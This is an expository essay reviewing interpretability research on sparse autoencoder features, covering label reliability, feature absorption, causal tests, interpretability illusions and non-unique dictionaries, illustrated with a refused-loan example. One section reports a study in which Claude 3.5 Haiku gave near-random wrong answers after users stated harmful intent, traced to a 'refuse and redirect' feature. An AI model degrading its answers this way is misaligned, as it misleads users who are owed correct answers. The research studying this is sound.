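Some of the score may not come from the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a small scorer that was never given labels reached 83% of the score the same model reached when trained with them. It could use clues in how researchers had built the test, such as the number of marked words. A score of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence for a label unless someone has checked how well a scorer does without it, though the result does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

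### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined the features behind such labels in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Some features behaved as their labels suggest. One in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

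A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Features in layers 6 and 19 had the same label, but all three behaved differently. Another feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". A feature for "financial and regulatory terms related to government policies and economic frameworks" was active on 96.55% of all tokens. That feature would look highly relevant in an account of the refused loan, even though it would also have been active on unrelated text such as a recipe.

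They also tested whether labels separate similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee or something close to it, and they chose a set of ten words that should suit each one best. By their measure, the matching feature was the most active of the five on only two of the five sets.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to test the method and do not present them as representative, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have failures that are so easy to find.

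### Cases that a feature misses

The word "coffin" activates a feature whose label does not cover it. A feature can also stay inactive on a case its label does cover, which is harder to notice because people usually judge features by the passages that activate them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this second fault is. They used an autoencoder with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature they tested, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. The method uses no labels, so a bad label cannot lower the result.

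Most features did well, but among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were the problem, people compared some of those that failed to activate the feature with the original passages, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

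A failure rate of about 6% among well-scored features is modest, but it comes from a favourable selection of features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but had to exclude almost 8,000 that were rarely active or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow.

One cause of low sensitivity is how the autoencoder is trained. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that appears to stand for "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

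The sparsity penalty explains why a feature can stay off when its concept is present. Suppose the activation for "short" contains two directions at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself, each at strength 1. An autoencoder that uses a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. It can instead point its "short" feature halfway between the two directions, use it at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and leave the "starts with S" feature off. This reconstructs the activation equally well and reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours it. The same can happen whenever one concept implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for Asia that is inactive on India.

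Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small simulation with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the more general feature developed this gap. In Gemma, ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, ablating it had no significant effect. The model had still represented the first letter, but the autoencoder had put that information into the "short" feature. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it.

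The general feature is inactive in the specific cases, which are often rare. Suppose the lender's model has an "immigration" feature, and a narrower feature for refugees has absorbed it. The immigration feature would then be inactive on refugees' applications. If refugees make up 2% of applicants from abroad, the feature can still be active for up to 98% of that group, and the passages where it is most active show no problem. A regulator who saw that the feature was inactive on a refugee's application could conclude that the applicant's move from abroad played no part in the decision, even though the risk of unfair treatment may be greatest in such a case. An inactive feature is therefore weaker evidence than an active one.

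Looking at one feature at a time will not reveal a gap between its label and the text that activates it. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Neither label looked wrong until the expert read the two features' passages side by side.

### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

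A feature's role in a decision includes how it changes the output, so even a perfect description of when it is active is incomplete. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared when features are active with how they change the output, using features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. An AI agent wrote one description of the text that activates a feature and another of the words that become more likely when the feature is stronger. It tested the first description on texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not, and the second against measured changes in the model's word scores.

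Both descriptions passed for 215 of 250 features. The two descriptions expressed different concepts for 70.7% of those 215. The concepts were still related for 63.7% of the 215. For example, a feature that responds to tourism promotes names such as Malibu and Kauai, and one that responds to the word "alone" promotes "horrible" and "cruel". Liu and colleagues could not establish a connection for the remaining 7%. One of these features responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

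The 70.7% depends on how strictly one defines "the same concept". Liu and colleagues count a feature for legal citations that promotes "Code" and "statutes" as a mismatch, but a feature for construction materials that promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as a match. A mismatch doesn't mean the model is malfunctioning, since its task is to predict the next words from the words it has read. But it does make the model's answers harder to explain, because a label based on the input doesn't show what the feature contributed to the answer. Suppose a "financial distress" feature is correctly labelled and strongly active when a model answers "refuse". The feature might have raised the score of "refuse", or it might have promoted words such as "hardship" and "urgent" and had little to do with the refusal.

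### Labels as hypotheses

Supporters of the method can reply that a label was only meant as a first guess. Ronge and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic themselves described automated labels as hypotheses in 2024. A wrong hypothesis is a reason to test further and revise it, and does not show that features mean nothing.

Liu and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply. Their agent revised its descriptions of 100 features for up to ten rounds, and the score for describing what activates a feature rose from 82.1% to 91.4%. This score is more demanding than the usual ones because it uses near misses instead of random passages. The process used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, which would come to more than 12 billion for a dictionary of 16,384 features. But an explanation of one refusal needs careful labels only for the features it cites. Labeling forty features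 would take about 30 million tokens, which is realistic when the stakes are high.

A better label can't fix a bad feature, and Kim and colleagues suggest that bad features are a larger problem than bad labels. Three experts used the Kim team's tool to sort all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. They judged 45% to 51% to be well explained. For another 5% to 9%, the passages had a clear pattern that the labels had missed, such as a shared piece of spelling, so a better label would help. But 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. A rule based only on the automated scores classified 58% of these incoherent features as well explained.

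These percentages are rough. Each expert assigned a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had sorted with help from an AI model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the individual experts scored about 0.4 and their combined judgments scored 0.62. All three experts agreed that incoherent features were the most common failure. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that 215 of 250 features passed both tests, but the two studies used different models and standards. Kim and colleagues also included passages on which a feature was only weakly active, where Bricken and colleagues had suspected that features might have mixed meanings.

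An accurate label for an absorbed feature might be "immigration, except refugees", plus an exception for every other case the feature misses. Someone has to think of each exception before they can test it, and the growing list makes the label the kind of easily varied explanation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn against. More testing can also produce a label that is accurate but less useful. "References to coffee" becomes "words containing the letters 'coff'", and "financial distress" might become "the words 'late' and 'overdue'". That last label would still matter to the risk officer, because it would mean the model may be reacting to vocabulary and not to an applicant's finances.

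The results therefore support the reply for features with a coherent pattern, once someone has tested their labels on texts like the one in question. For the refused loan, this means testing the label on real applications, including unusual ones, and checking what the feature promotes as well as what activates it. A label from a public database has usually had none of these tests, even if it comes with a score.

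## When a feature is a cause of a decision

Suppose careful tests have confirmed the label of the "problems with credit and payments" feature, and the feature was active when the model refused the loan. The model may still have refused for another reason.

### Active, informative or needed

People often confuse three claims about a feature and a decision: that the feature was active on the application; that its value carried relevant information, for example about whether the applicant would repay; and that the model would have decided differently without it. The first two can be true even if the feature had no effect on the decision.

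In *Circuits Updates*, a series of short research notes from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe asking a language model for the colour of grass. Two features were active on the same word of the question, and both seemed to be about green, judging by the text that activates them and the words they promote. Turning one down changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but turning the other down had no effect. An explanation that listed the active features would have included both, even though only one affected the answer when turned down.

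Most researchers rely on the counterfactual definition of causation that the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, as Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out. It is close to Woodward's test of what would have happened if things had been different. Applied to features, it gives three terms:

- A decision *counterfactually depends* on a feature if removing that feature, on this application, would have changed the decision.
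- A feature is *necessary* for refusals, over some range of applications, if the model never refuses one of them without it.
- A feature is *sufficient* for refusals, over some range of applications, if the model refuses every one of them on which the feature is present.

Ablating the feature on one application tests counterfactual dependence, and repeating the ablation on many refused applications tests necessity. To test sufficiency, a researcher adds the feature to applications that the model would otherwise approve. The range of applications tested matters, because a feature that is sufficient for refusal among people earning 32,000 may not be sufficient among people earning 320,000.

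### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose the lender's model refuses a loan when a score reaches 1. The payments feature and the immigration feature each add 1.2, and nothing else adds to the score. The table shows the results of ablation in this case and in one where each feature adds only 0.6.

| Features removed | Each adds 1.2 | Each adds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.4, refuse | 1.2, refuse |
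| Either one | 1.2, refuse | 0.6, approve |
| Both | 0, approve | 0, approve |

When each of the two features adds 1.2, either one is enough to produce the refusal, so ablating them one at a time doesn't identify a cause. When each adds 0.6, the refusal depends on both, so ablating either one reverses it completely. The effects of single ablations therefore can't be treated as shares of a decision that add up to 100%.

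In the 1.2 case, the applicant's move from abroad would have led to a refusal even with a perfect payment record. But a regulator who ablated only the immigration feature would still see a refusal and might conclude that the move was irrelevant. Ablating the payments feature is more informative. If the model then approves the loan while the immigration feature is still active, the immigration feature was not enough to cause the refusal by itself.

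Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. In a standard example that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The shattering doesn't depend on either throw, yet it would be odd to say that neither caused it. In a related case called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have hit the bottle if hers had missed.

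Preemption is known to occur in neural networks. Researchers have found "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when someone ablates the heads that usually do it, and a "Hydra effect", in which later parts of a network compensate for the loss of an earlier one. In both cases, the compensation reduces the effect of ablation on the network's output, so the removed part looks less important than it was.

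Simultaneous overdetermination is less well established. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, although redundancy is common. The contributions of several parts often add up, so each has a measurable effect. In the loan example, a researcher who recorded the score as well as the decision would notice that removing one feature lowers the score from 2.4 to 1.2. But recording the score won't reveal the effect if a later part of the network gives the same output for any score above 1, because the difference then disappears before anyone can measure it.

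Mueller recommends adding features where they are absent as well as ablating them where they are present. In the loan example, adding either feature to a clean application produces a refusal, so this test finds both causes. Another remedy is to ablate features in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If 100 features are active on a token, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to test.

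A further difficulty is that counterfactual dependence doesn't always pass along a chain of features. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but did not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt, might show that the payments feature strengthened a later feature, which raised the score of "refuse". Both links could be real even if the model would still have refused without the payments feature.

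Keeping only the features that affect the output directly avoids this mistake but misses features that act through other features. Mueller reexamined a published account of how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. The account included a feature for "the next number" with no apparent cause. Mueller traced the causes of that feature, instead of the causes of the output, and found that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing lists.

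### Harmful intent and wrong answers

Evidence has supported some claims that a feature causes a model's decision. In a note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers users who say they intend harm. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

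They then considered three explanations. The model might have lost the information about which answer was true. It might have picked out the true answer and reversed it at a late stage. Or something might have stopped it from picking out the true answer at all.

A feature for "correct answer" was still more active on the true option than on the false one in about 93% of cases, which counts against the first explanation. To test the other two, the researchers looked at the attention heads that normally select the answer. A head compares a query computed at the current token with a key at each earlier token, and copies more from tokens whose keys match the query well. Under harmful intent, these heads often attended more to the false option, so the error had already happened by this stage and no late reversal was needed to explain it.

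One feature on the query side seemed responsible. Across ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else, so the researchers labelled it "refuse and redirect". Combined with key-side features for harmful phrases, it lowered the heads' attention by 3.4 standard deviations more than the average for random pairs of features. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature. Weakening this one feature raised accuracy to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions, and shifted the heads' attention back to the true answers.

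This is strong evidence that most of the wrong answers depended on the feature. The intervention removed a specific effect of the harmful statements and changed the attention patterns as the explanation predicted. Weakening the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which supports the proposed route.

The explanation is less complete at the other end of that route. If harm-detection features on the true answer drive attention away from it, weakening the harm-detection feature the researchers had identified should also restore accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening that feature on the *false* answer, so that both options looked harmful, raised accuracy to 81%, but only when the researchers intervened at more layers and at earlier ones. They suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features. They also found that parts of the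 activations that their features did not capture interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways they could not yet describe.

The study also doesn't explain why the model has this mechanism. The base model, before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly with or without harmful intent, so later training must have played some part. The result doesn't show that the feature is sufficient for wrong answers either, which would require strengthening it on harmless questions. The 48.1% figure is close to what guessing between two options would give, so the mechanism seems to make the choice random more than it steers the model to the false answer. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the model deliberately withheld the truth.

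Leaving out the statement of harmful intent restores full accuracy, so researchers could tell that it caused the errors without using features. The features helped explain how it caused them, and in particular showed that the model still represented the right answer. Goel and Gurnee's team asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

### Predicting which features matter

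Researchers can't test every feature in a large dictionary, so they usually score each one by how closely its activity follows the behaviour they want to explain, and then intervene on the features with the highest scores. Guo, Li and Chen (October 2026) asked in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* whether these scores predict the effects of intervening.

In general, a correlation between a feature and a model's output doesn't show that the feature causes the output. Suppose two features always have the same value in ordinary text, but only the second affects the output, which rises by 1 when that feature rises by 1. A statistical fit of the output to the first feature would predict that raising the first by 1 also raises the output by 1. But raising the first while holding the second fixed has no effect. More examples of ordinary text wouldn't reveal the mistake,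 because the two features would be equal in all of them. In the loan model, a feature for late payments and another for the word "overdue" could be related in nearly this way.

Someone with access to the network can do better by computing gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each entry of an activation. If $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to it, and $F$ the output, the predicted average effect is

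$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

If a feature has a value of 2 and each unit of it raises the score of "refuse" by 0.3, the formula predicts that ablating the feature will lower the score by 0.6. One backward pass through the network per prompt gives all the required gradients.

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the features' activity was right in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing, partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had a predicted effect according to the gradient but little or none according to the probe. The probe read only the last token, where almost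 none of these features were ever active.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of a sentence about what people in Turkey speak. Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, and it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

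Gradients are also limited because they describe small changes. The predictions failed for most features when Guo and colleagues steered them at five times their highest observed value. A gradient also gives little information about a cause whose effect has levelled off, as in the version of the loan example where any score above 1 produces the same output. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a feature with a large predicted effect is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

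The features that a feature feeds into are also evidence of what it does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that, of the two "green" features, the one with no effect on the grass question fed into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. The other fed into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, turning down the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A feature can therefore be a cause of one answer and have no effect on another, even when both questions are about the same thing.

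To see whether this helps more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to have changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when given only the passages that most strongly activate each feature. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the first score suggests that the passages people normally use to label a feature are poor evidence of whether it caused a particular answer.

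### Effects that an intervention creates

All of these experiments rely on interventions, and the main objection to them is that changing an activation can put a network in a state it never reaches by itself. The output might then come from a route that plays no part in ordinary decisions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in a network with three hidden units, whose output always equals its input:

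$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The input reaches the output only through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds the input but has no connection to the output. The unit $h_2$ is connected to the output, but its value is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5 along a direction made up equally of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the patch spreads the difference over both units, which changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction carried the input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

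Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it correctly continued them with "Mary". Earlier research had found no significant role for the neurons of layer 8 in this task, and patching all of them together slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have a chosen effect when patched. Patching the single direction it found among those neurons reduced the preference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

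They don't conclude that patching is useless. Patching a direction that DAS found in the main stream of activations between layers reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. With the disconnected part of that direction removed, patching still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the input. But raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the $h_3$ direction also counts as disconnected. Without that part, the same patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the genuine route as an illusion.

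Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since patching the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model. They regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the model's preference between answers is a better measure than how often its answer changes, because several parts of a network often share one signal, and three parts with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer.

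The deeper disagreement is over whether these effects should be called illusions. Wu and colleagues work on causal abstraction, which matches a network to a simpler causal model. They regard the effects as facts about how a network represents information, and think a good method should find them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in their toy network, where rotating the axes of the hidden layer can make the illusory direction the genuine one. They reply that such a rotation would have to mix separate components in a real network.

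Wu and colleagues are right that the test isn't conclusive on its own. But an explanation of the refused loan is about what happened on one ordinary run of the model. In the toy network, $h_2$ is zero on every ordinary run, so it can't be part of such an explanation, even though a patch can make it produce the right output.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, that three common intervention methods all move activations away from the values a network produces naturally, including replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's copy of it. This can happen because combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, for example, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second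 coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if the later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They add that the same shift can be harmless for one claim about a network and pernicious for another.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could tell the two apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and designed them to stay inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew which of their 1.4 million interventions had succeeded through a hidden pathway. Simple measures of how far an intervention had moved an activation did not identify these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the measures did worse than chance in every model. Liu and Chen's own method restricts later neurons to the range of values they take on ordinary inputs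 and checks whether the intervention still has its effect. It worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

The results for unmodified models are mostly reassuring. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when Liu and Chen forced DAS to avoid the directions most likely to be genuine. These are possible but unconfirmed cases of the illusion, and the check would miss pathways that stay within the normal range.

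DAS is especially prone to this problem because it searches for whatever direction changes the output. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. Sparse autoencoders have an advantage because their training doesn't use the output. Ablating a feature is also usually a milder change than steering it, because most features are at zero most of the time. But a researcher who tests thousands of features and reports the one with the largest effect is also searching for whatever changes the output. Steering at high strength is even riskier. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15, and Ronge and colleagues found that steering results varied with the layer, strength and context.

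### Finding a fact and changing it

Research on editing facts had already distinguished where a network can be changed from where an answer comes from. In causal tracing, a form of activation patching, researchers garbled the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", and restored the activations one layer at a time. They used the results to decide which layers to edit to replace a fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J reproduced correctly. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Makelov and colleagues later explained these results by suggesting that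 an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the weights it changes store the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier researchers had selected the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then edited them to make the model more truthful. Editing random heads in the same way had much less effect, which seemed to confirm the choice. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, editing random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone worked as well as retraining the whole model to be truthful. None of the five had stood out in the original selection.

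A successful edit shows that changing some location in the model is sufficient to control a behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the model normally relies on that location. If a lender's engineers stopped unwanted refusals by adjusting one feature, they might have a useful repair and still not know why the model had refused those applicants.

Recent studies differ on how consistently a model's knowledge can be localised. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool that traced one model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing, ablation and gradients all identified the same locations in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, these were also the best places to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. The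 correlation was 0.33 in the other model, Dream, because edits also worked at many layers where tracing had found little.

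## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Before researchers can ablate a feature, they have to choose a set of features, and another team might divide the same activations differently. This possibility supports an argument against feature-level explanation in general:

1. Several decompositions fit the same network equally well.
2. These decompositions give different reasons for the same decision.
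3. If several accounts fit equally well and give different reasons, none of them can be the explanation.

If all three premises are true, no set of features explains the refused loan, however carefully someone has tested the labels and effects.

### Two dictionaries for one refusal

Suppose an application produces an activation with only two entries, (2, 1). The model adds them to get a refusal score and refuses if the score is 1.5 or more. Here the score is 3, so the model refuses. Two researchers train autoencoders on this model and get different dictionaries.

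| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | "low income" (1, 0) and "short credit history" (0, 1) | "low income and short history" (1, 1) and "low income" (1, 0) |
| The activation (2, 1) | 2 × "low income" + 1 × "short credit history" | 1 × "low income and short history" + 1 × "low income" |
| Score without "low income" | 1, accept | 2, refuse |
| Score without the other feature | 2, refuse | 1, accept |

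Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly with two features. Under A, the refusal depends on low income and not on credit history. Under B, removing "low income" does not change the refusal, which depends on the combined feature.

Part of the conflict is about what words mean. "Low income" has the same direction in both dictionaries, but its strength is 2 in A and 1 in B, so ablating it subtracts (2, 0) in A and (1, 0) in B. The subtraction in B leaves some low income in the combined feature, so the researchers could accept each other's arithmetic and still disagree about which subtraction counts as removing low income.

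Other applications might distinguish the two dictionaries. An applicant with a good income and a short credit history could produce the activation (0, 1). Dictionary A can rebuild that activation from its features, but B can't, because feature values are never negative. If the training data contain no such applicants, both dictionaries fit every case, and the usual training loss is lower for B. With every direction scaled to length 1, the feature strengths add up to 3 under A but only about 2.41 (√2 + 1) under B, so B has the lower sparsity penalty regardless of how the model computes its score.

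### Larger dictionaries and new seeds

Real dictionaries also differ. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting doesn't always change the explanation for a decision. If a larger dictionary replaces "late payments" with "late card payments" and "late rent payments", the explanation is still late payments.

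Dictionaries can also combine concepts, as B does. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, so that a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates a single feature. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, although they add no information beyond the six.

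Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find "canonical" units, which are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). They trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions from an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, to rewrite each one as a sum of about four simpler features. A feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts that included science, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that many features are not atomic. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so a feature may also contain something its parts do not.

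They also compared dictionaries of different sizes. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half its size. They concluded that no single size gives a unique and complete list of features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They left open whether canonical units exist.

A result that depends on the random seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's starting weights, is harder to defend than one that depends on dictionary size, which a researcher can choose for stated reasons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed and matched each feature in one with its best counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the match was close in both the encoder and the decoder. The autoencoders shared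 42% of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. If an explanation of a refusal cited features like these, it might do so only because of the seed.

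The instability varies with the method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among autoencoders trained with the penalty on the sum of feature values than among those that keep a fixed number of features active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 fixed-number autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, although their similarity test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

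The recurring features also mattered more to the copied activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones were active, and this still did less damage than removing the stable ones. The unstable features often responded to fragments of spelling, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Different seeds seem to divide this region along different axes, much as A and B divide the same plane.

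A feature that recurs in nearly every run is therefore a much better candidate for inclusion in an explanation than one found in a single run. But the small effect of unstable features is an average over ordinary text, so one of them could still matter a great deal in an unusual application.

### Random networks and random directions

If many different dictionaries pass the usual tests, the tests may be too easy. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and training autoencoders on the randomized models. These models had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for their features scored about as well as the labels for the trained models' features.

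The label scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token got new random numbers every time it occurred. This suggests that some of the structure autoencoders find comes from the text and is preserved by random weights, although Heap and colleagues did not settle the cause. In later layers, the trained network's features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the random networks' features mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks, but their result means that a high label score is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

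*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, using trained models, including Gemma-2-2B, but restricting what the autoencoder could learn. One version had to keep its random starting directions, another could adjust them only slightly, and a third had to keep its random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding features for known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model.

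Such results support the first premise if "fit equally well" means "score equally well on current tests", but they don't show that the decompositions are equally correct. In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so a correct decomposition existed. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Because autoencoders can miss most of a correct set of features when one exists, disagreement between dictionaries for a real network shows that the method does not find a unique set, but leaves open whether the network has one.

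### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also start with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses and then look for its steps inside the network. The theory behind this approach is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposed as a foundation for interpretability, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state its central condition as follows:

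$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

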